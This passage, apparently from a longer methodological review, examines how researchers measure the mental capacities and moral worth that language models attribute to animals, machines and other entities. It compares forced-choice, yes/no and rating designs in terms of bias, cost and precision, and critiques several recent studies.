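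The formula also works only if the scale has room for the bias. Suppose a model's stance is 9 for a dog and 6 for a crab, and it has a bias of 2 toward higher numbers. It would rate them 11 and 8, but the scale stops at 10, so the difference shrinks from 3 to 2. Shares of "yes" answers are compressed in the same way well before they reach 100%. If a change to the model raises the log-odds of "yes" from 0 to 1, the share rises from 50% to 73%. With a constant bias of 3 toward "yes" in log-odds, the same change raises the share only from 95% to 98%.

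Response bias may well differ between the conditions in Kim and colleagues' comparison, since a model without its refusal direction could be more inclined to affirm whatever a question asks about. The model's ratings of humans are a partial check. A uniform upward shift would have raised them by about 2 points, the same as the ratings of technology, and the scale had room for that. They rose by 0.57, which was not statistically significant. Greater randomness in the answers wouldn't explain the results either, because it would have lowered the ratings of humans toward the middle of the scale.

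A less uniform bias would fit much better. Suppose the changed model gave 24% of its answers regardless of the question, and those answers averaged 9.4. Technology would then rise from 1.88 to 3.7, animals from 4.04 to 5.3, and humans from 7.00 to only 7.6. The reported averages for all five groups other than the model itself are within 0.4 of what this would produce. Only the self-rating is clearly higher, at 4.77 instead of 3.9. This calculation doesn't show that the models answered this way, but the published averages can't rule it out. With the consciousness direction added, every group averages between 6.8 and 7.6, much as if the answer were about 7 whatever the question. The model then attributes nearly as much mind to cars and televisions as to people, so its ratings have lost most of the distinctions that made them informative.

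Control questions would help to decide between these explanations. Kim and colleagues wrote control questions about physical properties, such as a robot's durability and a cheetah's speed, and used them to compare directions inside Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning. The direction for affirming minds had turned away from the direction for refusing harmful requests, while the direction for physical properties had not shifted significantly. This suggests that training affected mental attributions in particular, but it doesn't test the ratings. A researcher could test them by asking for ratings of physical properties before and after the change. The most useful properties would be ones the entity lacks, such as wheels on a mountain, because their ratings should be low and a bias toward high numbers could raise them the most.

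The size of a difference also depends on the question. The first paper measured belief in God with four options, from never having believed to always having believed, scored from 0 to 10. Removing the refusal direction raised the average by 2.94, or 29% of the range. The later paper used six steps from "Don't believe" to "Know God exists", and the same change to the same models raised the average by 0.23, or 5% of the range. The two papers agree much more closely on the ratings of mind, which rose by 1.62 and 1.55 for animals, and by 2.13 and 1.78 for technology.

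### Sixteen entities and sixty-five capacities

*Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind* (2026) pairs each of 16 entities (humans, animals, machines, organisations and supernatural beings) with all 65 statements about mental capacities taken from earlier research, including that of Gray and colleagues. For each of the 1,040 combinations, it collected 178 ratings of agreement from 0 to 7. The full set of combinations shows how the model rates a fish's emotions as well as a cheetah's, which a questionnaire that asks only about the cheetah's emotions and the fish's free will can't show.

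The main finding is about how the capacities relate to one another, not about rating levels or differences between conditions. According to the study's abstract, the ratings follow a recognisably human pattern, but the capacities are less distinct from one another than in human data. One dimension accounts for 57% of the variance in the ratings and the next for 15%.

This compression may reflect what the model has learned about minds, but response bias could contribute to it. Every prompt used the same template with agreement at the high end, and statements such as "can have emotions" assert a capacity. A constant tendency to agree would leave the correlations between capacities unchanged, but if the tendency varied between entities or repeats, it would raise or lower all 65 ratings together and make the capacities seem less distinct than they are. Reversed statements, such as "is unable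 to remember things", would reveal this tendency because it would raise agreement with them too.

The reported reliability of 0.997 doesn't address this problem. It comes from a formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings,

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of a single rating, here 0.67. With 178 ratings, even an r of 0.1 would give 0.95. The result means that another 178 answers to the same prompts would have nearly the same averages. It doesn't show what a differently worded prompt would produce. Single answers were much less settled: for 31% of the prompts, the 178 ratings included both 0 and 7, although one stray answer at each end is enough for that.

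Averages over many capacities can also hide differences between them. Across the 65 statements, machines scored on average only 0.34 points below animals, while organisations scored 2.34 below. But the statements cover remembering things and thinking logically as well as feeling pain and panic, so a model could attribute reasoning to machines and pain to animals and still rate the two almost equally overall. A researcher studying whether models attribute pain to crabs or chatbots would need the ratings for pain alone.

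### Attributions of moral worth

A model may attribute pain to an animal without attributing much moral worth to it. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) studied attributions of moral worth and concluded that models recognise speciesism, which is discrimination on the basis of species, but seldom condemn it. Their largest test consists of 1,003 speciesist statements, most of them about eating animals, hunting them or wearing their skins. They asked 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

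Both figures are levels, and the first can't show that models recognize speciesism. Every statement in the test is speciesist, so a model that always answered "speciesist" would score 100%. In signal detection terms, the test measures hits but not false alarms. Adding a matched set of harmless statements would make it possible to measure both. For example, one of the speciesist statements praises the durability of boots made of buffalo hide, and its counterpart could praise the durability of rubber boots.

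The second figure may partly reflect politeness. The statements are in the first person, as if the user had written them, so a model that labels one "morally wrong" is criticising the user. Attributing the same statements to a third person would show how much politeness affects the figure. Comparing 86% with 34% doesn't remove either problem, because the two questions use different labels and each may have its own bias.

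Comparisons within the moral question are more reliable. The models classed 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. The labels were the same throughout and no share is near 0% or 100%, so a constant preference for "acceptable" would not produce this order. However, the statements about fur could be cruder than those about meat, and tone would then explain part of the difference.

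Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three sets of questions that psychologists had used with people. The first was the Speciesism Scale, on which respondents rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7. The models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3, compared with about 3.6 for Americans. At least one statement is reversed, so that agreeing with it lowers the score. This reduces the effect of acquiescence but removes it only if half the statements are reversed. If only one is, two-thirds of the effect remains in the average. Acquiescence would make the models look more speciesist, so it can't explain their low scores, but a tendency to disagree could.

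The other two sets seem to contradict each other. In the first, a rescuer can save only one of two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs. The models nearly always chose to save one human even over 100 animals, and they favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did. In the second, there is only enough medicine for one patient, either a human or a chimpanzee. When the scenario gave both patients equal cognitive capacities, every model chose the midpoint of the scale ("Equally right to save either"), while people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee.

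Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to cognitive capacity and assume that humans have more of it than dogs or pigs. That would explain both results, but the questions also differ in format. Models can answer the boat question by choosing a boat or "can't decide", while the medicine question has a graded scale whose midpoint endorses equality. The medicine question also draws attention to cognitive capacity, and the researchers note that models might respond to an irrelevant attribute if the prompt emphasised it in the same way. The shift in answers between versions of the medicine question is better evidence than the answers to either version alone, since only the patients' capacities change. In both sets, the researchers asked again whenever an answer was invalid, so refusals don't appear in the results.

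In the paper's last test, four models continued short phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal, with no answer options to choose from. They went along with the phrase 59.4% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but objected or refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. The prompts differed only in the animal, which rules out most effects of format. However, developers may have trained the models to avoid text that upsets people, so a refusal to write about killing dogs doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives dogs more moral worth.

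Forced choices rank entities by moral worth but don't measure how much worth a model attributes to each. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes in four domains. One domain covered saving different numbers of animals, including humans. Every pair appeared in both orders. Within each species, the values fitted to the choices rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so the choices clearly depended on what the options said. Between species, the number saved often mattered little. Kimi K2.5 placed saving two humans slightly above saving 60 African elephants, and Qwen3.6 Plus placed saving 60 cockroaches below every outcome that involved another species. The fitted values have no zero point, so even the lowest rank doesn't show that a model attributes no worth to cockroaches.

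### Answers about the model itself and other AI systems

A model's answers about AI systems are a special case because its developers may have trained it to give a particular answer. The exchanges that Kim and colleagues used to find the consciousness direction include denials such as "As a language model, I am not sentient". A model trained on many such sentences would probably deny sentience in ratings, in yes/no questions of both polarities and in free text. Methods for removing response bias would then correctly identify the denial as the model's stance. This agreement would show that the answer is stable, but not that it is sincere, since a model trained to claim feelings could be just as consistent.

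The same three models rate their own mind at 2.17, 4.77 or 7.04, depending on the condition, and changing the network doesn't reveal which answer is sincere either. Removing one direction doesn't return a model to its state before training, and even a model without safety training continues text by people who write about machine minds in many ways. Part of the rise to 7.04 also comes from how the researchers chose the setting. They considered only settings that raised the answers to a separate set of questions about the model's own consciousness by 2 to 7 points, and among those they favoured larger rises. They didn't select for the rise for animals and natural objects, so that result is more informative.

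Kim and colleagues also report that the models' self-ratings don't differ significantly from their ratings of chatbots in any condition. But the self-rating averages answers about consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and having a soul, while the chatbot rating averages answers about intentions, emotions and having a mind of one's own. The result is consistent with the models classing themselves as chatbots, but comparing the ratings directly would require asking the models both sets of questions about themselves and about chatbots.

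The later paper suggests that the models have an "AI-centric bias", partly because the changes raised the ratings of technology and chatbots furthest above human levels. The published averages only partly support this. Without the refusal direction, the models rated natural objects 1.97 above the human average, chatbots 1.82 and technology 1.80. With the consciousness direction added, technology was furthest above the human average, but natural objects were still further above it than chatbots. A bias toward things that resemble the model shouldn't favour natural objects such as mountains and the wind over chatbots.

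In the forced choices of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro both ranked saving one "artificial intelligence" level with saving one cockroach, at the bottom of their lists. The paper presented the options in both orders, which rules out a simple position effect. But the models may have learned to choose living things over machines whenever they are asked, or the ranking may reflect uncertainty about what saving an AI from dying would mean.

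### Whether the measured preferences affect behaviour

If a model's answers reflect something it cares about, they should predict what it does in other tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with writing competitions. It ranked outcomes using scales fitted to the models' choices, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt had two versions, which differed only in whether the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Three other models judged each pair of entries in both orders without knowing the outcomes.

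Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The study then changed other parts of the prompt to check that the tasks and judges could detect a difference in effort.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
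| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome against a standard charitable outcome | 48.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better entries when asked to, and worse ones when winning would fund something harmful. Their own rankings of the outcomes had no such effect, even when the two outcomes were further apart on a model's scale or reasoning was switched on for the essays. Entries written for the chance to save 1,000 human lives were no better than those written with nothing at stake. The confidence interval leaves room for a small effect, but asking for effort gave an advantage of almost 27 points over an even split, while any advantage from the rankings is unlikely to exceed 4.

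The experiment didn't include the newest frontier models, and more than half the pairs ended in ties. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a coherent ranking need not work as an incentive. The paper goes further, suggesting that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion depends on which behaviour matters, because a model that gives worse medical advice to some nationalities would be dangerous even if it never worked harder to earn a reward.

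### Whether the stance could still be a belief

Someone who calls a model's stance on crab pain a belief can reply that the experiment tested preferences. Believing that crabs feel pain gives a model a reason to act only if it also wants to prevent pain. A person, for example, can be certain that lobsters suffer and still boil them. This seems the best reply, and it means that the null result is little evidence for or against attributions of pain. The reply works less well for attributions of moral worth, since thinking that an animal's life matters normally involves some willingness to act on it.

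A second reply is that good work shouldn't depend on the prize. A conscientious translator does the same job whichever charity benefits, but may still prefer one of them. However, a plea for effort improved the models' work, so it wasn't already the best they could produce. Perhaps the prompt sets the standard they write to, and a sponsor's promise doesn't change it. But the harmful outcomes did change the quality of the work, so the consequences of winning have some effect.

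Other behaviour could also show the effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites Slama et al. (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. We would expect an attribution to guide advice more than task performance. If a user asks how to keep crabs, a model that attributes pain to them could mention this without having to work harder. The speciesism study, which Kim and colleagues cite to suggest that a model's beliefs about animals' capacities affect its decisions, is weaker evidence. The prompt for its chimpanzee dilemma stated each patient's cognitive capacity, so the models' choices show that they used this information, but not whether they would act on their own attributions.

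The last reply relies on the behavioural definition of belief, which requires only consistent answers, so the failure to influence essays is irrelevant. This is coherent, but it makes the word "belief" much less informative, because a reader would normally expect a belief about crab pain to also affect recipes and care instructions.

A researcher could check whether a model's attributions guide its advice by extending the test with cooking or handling instructions for crabs to 20 animals. The model would rate each animal's capacity for pain in a separate conversation, and a judge who doesn't know the ratings would count the precautions in the instructions. A correlation between ratings and precautions across animals would be some evidence that they do. The researcher would also have to control for how often human writers recommend precautions for each animal, since a model could reproduce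 both the usual opinion about lobsters and the usual lobster recipe without using one to produce the other.

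## What each design costs and how finely it resolves

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much pain a model attributes to 13 entities, the number in Gray and colleagues' survey, and samples every prompt ten times. The entities form 78 pairs, so forced choices in both orders take 78 × 2 × 10 = 1,560 calls. Yes/no questions in both polarities, each printed once with "Yes" first and once with "No" first, take 13 × 4 × 10 = 520 calls.

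For n entities, the totals are 10n(n − 1) and 40n. They are equal at five entities, and above that the total for pairs soon becomes much larger.

| Entities | All pairs, both orders | Ten comparisons per entity, both orders | Yes/no, both polarities and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | – | 160 |
| 13 | 1,560 | 1,300 | 520 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 500 | 2,495,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

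The numbers in the third column grow in proportion to the length of the list because each entity appears in a fixed number of comparisons. There is some evidence that leaving out the other pairs loses little accuracy. Licht and colleagues used only 1% to 11% of the possible pairs in their three sets of political texts, or about 20 to 38 comparisons per text. Doubling the number of pairs in one set hardly changed how well the models' choices matched human judgments. Mazeika and colleagues used 12,746 questions for an experiment with 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 pairs.

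Most of the reduction in calls comes from skipping pairs. Adaptive selection then uses the remaining calls on pairs whose order is still in doubt. With 13 entities, a researcher could start with 26 random pairs, four per entity, and add the 13 pairs closest together on the first fitted scale. That halves the number of calls to 780, which is still more than the yes/no questions need. A chain of 12 pairs would be enough to connect all the entities, but an error in one pair would shift every entity beyond it.

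If the model's token probabilities are available, one call can replace ten samples, and the totals for 13 entities fall to 156 and 52.

### Where the √2 comes from

Forced choices cost more to run, but in theory they separate close entities better. Suppose the evidence for pain varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 higher for the crab than for the chatbot. The sensitivity d′ is 1. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* puts the neutral cut-off for a yes/no answer halfway between the two averages. The crab's evidence is above that cut-off in Φ(1/2), or 69%, of conversations, and the chatbot's is below it equally often.

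In a forced choice, the model compares two draws. Their difference is still 1 on average, but its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The model chooses the crab whenever the difference is above zero, which happens in Φ(1/√2), or 76%, of conversations. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gives the same figure for observers who must say which of two intervals contained a signal.

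To get 76% of yes/no answers right, the model would need a d′ of √2, because Φ(√2/2) is also 0.76. Researchers therefore divide the sensitivity from a two-option forced choice by √2 before comparing it with the sensitivity from yes/no answers. In Lesmes and colleagues' experiments, the same people's thresholds differed between the two formats by less than about 12% on average. But the relation sometimes fails when people discriminate between two stimuli instead of detecting one, according to *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* (Langley, 2006). Comparing a crab with a dog is closer to discrimination than to detection.

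The advantage also shrinks on longer lists. For the crab and the chatbot alone, forced choices need about half as many calls as yes/no questions for the same precision. With more entities, each yes/no answer about the crab counts toward every comparison that involves the crab. If a researcher spreads N calls evenly over n entities that are all close to each other and to the model's cut-off, the standard error of the distance between two of them is about

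√(π(n − 1) / N) from forced choices between all pairs, and

√(πn / N) from yes/no questions.

With 13 entities and 1,560 calls, the standard error of the difference between two entities is 0.155 for forced choices and 0.162 for yes/no questions, in units of the evidence's standard deviation, so the two formats are almost equally precise. The original yes/no design used 520 calls, which gives a standard error of 0.28.

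Forced choices have a clearer advantage far from the cut-off. If a cat is 3 above the cut-off and a dog is 4 above it, the model answers "yes" to both more than 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart with yes/no questions would take thousands of calls. In a direct comparison, the model would pick the dog 76% of the time.

Research on human perception seems to show the opposite, that yes/no questions are more efficient. Lesmes and colleagues cite earlier findings that, for the same number of trials, yes/no thresholds have a standard deviation only 25% to 50% as large as forced-choice thresholds. *Are you sure?*, a study of visual detection, explains that a correct answer to a two-option question has a 50% chance of being a lucky guess. In those experiments one option is always blank, so the share of correct answers can only vary between 50% and 100%. When a language model chooses between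 a crab and a chatbot, either can win, so the crab's share can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The human result does apply if the researcher compares every entity with a stone to find a zero point. An entity with no pain would then win half the time, and small amounts of pain would be hard to distinguish from guessing, so yes/no questions are a better use of model calls for that purpose.

### Why the relation may fail for a language model

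The √2 relation assumes that the evidence varies equally for both entities. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption on three small open models, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence that the answer was correct. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature.

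Unequal variances make d′ depend on the cut-off. Suppose the evidence for clear positives has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the evidence for clear negatives has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a strict cut-off at 1.5, the model answers "yes" to 37% of the positives and 7% of the negatives, and the usual formula gives a d′ of 1.17. With a lenient cut-off at −0.5, the shares are 84% and 69%, and d′ is 0.50. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) found that, in 11 sets of human data, d′ from yes/no answers averaged 1.85, compared with 1.43 for a measure that allows for unequal variance. A forced choice between two stimuli largely cancels the difference in variance, so using d′ for both formats can make yes/no answers look more sensitive than they are.

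A person's sensory evidence changes from one trial to the next, but a language model generally computes the same first-token probabilities for the same prompt. Much of the variation in its answers comes from the random draw, which the researcher controls through the temperature. Cacioli expected a higher temperature to move only the cut-off, but it also changed the measured sensitivity. So a comparison of formats has to, at a minimum, use the same temperature for both.

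The theory behind forced choice treats the two draws as independent, but the model reads both entities before it answers, so mentioning a chatbot may change how it assesses the crab. The theory also assumes that a respondent can always tell which draw is larger. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* questions this for people, who may guess when two stimuli seem equal. A language model may instead choose the same letter each time. Even a moderate position bias can remove the advantage of forced choice. If the pull toward the first option is equivalent to 1.5 units of evidence, the model chooses the crab 96% of the time when it is listed first and 36% when it is listed second, and the average falls from 76% to 66%.

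Yes/no answers may not be graded. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. The share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. This is reasonable, since a tool that helps a little may still be a wise choice. Similarly, a model could say "yes" equally often to "Can a dog feel pain?" and "Can a crab feel pain?" while attributing far more pain to the dog, because both questions are only about whether the animal can feel any pain.

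Cacioli also ran the closest test of how the formats relate in language models, comparing sensitivity estimated from the models' confidence in their own answers with sensitivity in a four-option forced choice. The forced-choice values were higher by 1.9 units on average, and the two measures did not correlate significantly across five fields of knowledge in any of the models. But one model got 97.5% of the forced choices right and another 94.5%, which left little room for differences between fields. The tasks also differed, because a model may recognise a listed answer that it could not produce unaided. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the √2 relation between a yes/no question and a two-option choice.

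How well each format matches an outside standard may matter more in practice. Licht and colleagues had five open models judge political texts, either by comparing pairs or by rating single texts from 1 to 9, and compared the results with scores fitted to people's choices. Plain ratings did worse than pairs because they clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. When the researchers weighted each number by its token probability and included five examples in the prompt, ratings did as well as pairs or better. For the negativity of advertisements, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.92 for ratings by Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.87 for its comparisons. Comparing pairs therefore took more computation without being more precise, at least for texts that contain the features being judged.

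### What more samples can and cannot narrow

If a model picks the crab in a share p of n independent samples, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 0.6, 20 samples give a standard error of √(0.24/20) = 0.11 and an approximate 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.81. With 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.24/100) = 0.05 and the interval is 0.50 to 0.70. The 1,560-call design collects 20 samples for each pair, which is too few to distinguish a share of 0.6 from an even split, and even 100 samples are barely enough.

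These intervals describe what would happen if the researcher sent the same prompt again. They say nothing about a different wording, which may have a different underlying share. Let w be the standard deviation of the underlying share across reasonable wordings. With W wordings and K samples of each, the standard error of the average is about

√(w²/W + v/(WK))

where v is the average sampling variance of a single answer. Suppose the average share is 0.6 and w is 0.15, which makes v about 0.22.

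| Wordings | Samples of each | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |

With one wording, increasing the number of calls from 100 to 10,000 leaves the error almost unchanged. Spreading the original 100 calls over ten wordings more than halves it, provided the wordings all ask the same question.

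The same reasoning applies to entities when the claim is about a whole class. A researcher who concludes that a model attributes more pain to animals than to machines, based on six animals and four machines, has a sample of ten, however often the model answered. Huang handled this carefully in his study of moral dilemmas, which comprised 1,353,104 calls. He says the calls make the cell estimates stable but don't add degrees of freedom. He calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling from at most 18 dilemmas, keeping all the answers to each dilemma together. A claim about crabs alone requires more than one description of a crab, but no additional species.

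### The designs side by side

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* associates forced choices with position bias and judgments of single items with criterion bias, a tendency to give one of the two answers too often. Each design still has other problems after the usual versions are balanced. For instance, the four versions of each yes/no question (two polarities, each in two answer orders) can't separate a pull toward the word "yes" from verdict attachment, a pull toward affirming whatever the question asks. Separating them requires neutral labels such as A and B, with each letter standing for "yes" equally often, which doubles the number of versions to eight.

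The call counts in the table assume 13 entities, one wording and ten samples per prompt. The rating scale runs once in each direction.

| Design | Zero point | Small differences | Biases balanced | Biases left | Calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, all pairs | None | Good between close entities | Order and letter together | Tie-breaking habits, position lock, wording of descriptions | 1,560 | Written answers |
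| Forced choice, half the pairs | None | Good if the close pairs are included | Order and letter together | As above, plus errors from weak links | 780 | Written answers, in several rounds |
| Forced choice with "neither" and "both equally" | Partial, from "neither" | Poor if the model often abstains | Order and letter, if all options rotate | Trained rules about neutrality | 1,560 or more | Written answers |
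| Yes/no, polarity × order | The model's own cut-off | Good only near the cut-off | Order, answer word and verdict | Doubt counted as "no", inexact opposites | 520 | Written answers |
| Neutral labels, polarity × label × order | The model's own cut-off | Good only near the cut-off | Order, letter and verdict, each measured separately | Doubt counted as denial, inexact opposites | 1,040 | Written answers |
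| Rating from 0 to 100 | Stated on the scale | Moderate, limited by clustering | Direction of the scale | Favourite numbers, errors at the ends | 260 | Written answers; token probabilities for weighting |
| Free text, then classified | From explicit denials | Poor | No printed options to balance | Wording, the classifier's judgment | 130, plus 130 to classify | Written answers and a second model |

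Token probabilities are harder to get for ratings than for a choice between two letters. When Licht and colleagues had GPT-4o rate texts from 1 to 9, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and these usually lacked at least one of the nine digits for more than 90% of texts. The missing digits must have been improbable, so the probability-weighted average of the remaining digits may still be close to the average over all nine.

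### Ranking many entities

Ranking 100 animals and machines doesn't require a zero point. A researcher could reasonably start by having the model rate each entity once in each scale direction with each of five wordings, which takes 1,000 calls. If token probabilities are available, the ratings weighted by them may be enough. Otherwise, the researcher can use the ratings to choose 500 pairs to compare, ten per entity, mostly of entities with similar ratings but including some that are far apart on the list. Sampling each pair twice in each order adds 2,000 calls, for a total of 3,000, compared with 99,000 for the full design.

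Two samples per prompt would be too few to judge any single pair, but the fitted scale combines about 40 choices for each entity. Under the ideal assumptions above, and if the pairs connect the list well, the standard error between two entities is about 0.4, so entities less than about 0.8 apart could not be reliably told apart. Wording is less of a problem for rankings than for levels. In Huang's study, scores for how well one randomly chosen form of the rating question preserved the order of the dilemmas ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

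Along with the ranking, the researcher should publish an interval for each rank, the number of comparisons per entity, the estimated order effect and the share of position-locked pairs. The researcher should also report accuracy on held-out choices separately for close pairs.

### Deciding whether a model attributes pain at all

To test whether a model attributes any pain to crabs, a researcher can use yes/no questions, since comparisons with other animals help little. Five wordings, both polarities, both answer orders and five samples of each version require 100 calls per entity, or 1,000 for a crab, a chatbot and eight control entities. Another 100 free-text answers about the crab and the chatbot would show whether the model takes a position when the format doesn't require one.

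A model may answer "no" because of a bias toward that word or because it applies a strict cut-off, and only the cut-off is part of its stance. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, asking, for example, "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant acting. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four had seemed reluctant to act mainly because of a bias toward the word "no". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers separated out that bias.

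The researcher should decide in advance what will count as an attribution. One possible rule requires a positive stance in at least four of the five wordings, an overall interval above zero, and more affirmations than denials in free text. If the formats disagree, the researcher should report that the attribution depends on the format. The researcher should also publish the share of "yes" answers in each version, the results for the controls, the spread between wordings, and the counts of refusals and "it depends". Without these figures, readers can't tell whether an average stance of zero comes from a model that is undecided, one that always says "no", or one that affirms pain in half the wordings and denies it in the rest.

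### Detecting a change after retraining

To test whether retraining has changed a model's attributions, a researcher should send identical prompts to both versions and calculate the difference for each prompt, so that constant effects of wording cancel. Several wordings are still necessary, because retraining may change the response to one phrase and not another. A researcher needs about 350 samples from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the crab's share from 0.6 to 0.7 at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 samples from each, the standard error of the difference is nearly 0.07, and a real rise of 0.1 would often go undetected.

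A model's share of "yes" answers can change because its sensitivity changed or because its cut-off moved, and the share alone doesn't show which. Dong and colleagues shifted the cut-off in four models, without a significant change in sensitivity, by training each one on the output of a copy of itself whose internal activations they had altered. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the cut-off. Ordinary updates may move the cut-off too, since two releases of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters had cut-offs on opposite sides of neutral. If a retrained model answers "yes" more often about crabs, it may be answering "yes" more readily about everything. Control items would reveal this if they are hard enough. Forced choices between the crab and its neighbours would add a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off.

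The comparison also needs a third model given the same amount of training on unrelated text, because Nutter and colleagues' results suggest that training can make choices less decisive across a whole list. Only a change beyond the third model's is evidence that the content of the training had an effect. The researcher should publish the differences by prompt, the sensitivity and cut-off on the control items before and after training, and the share of position-locked pairs in each version. The researcher should also report the exact model versions, dates, temperature and reasoning settings, since a difference in any of them could produce the same change in the average.
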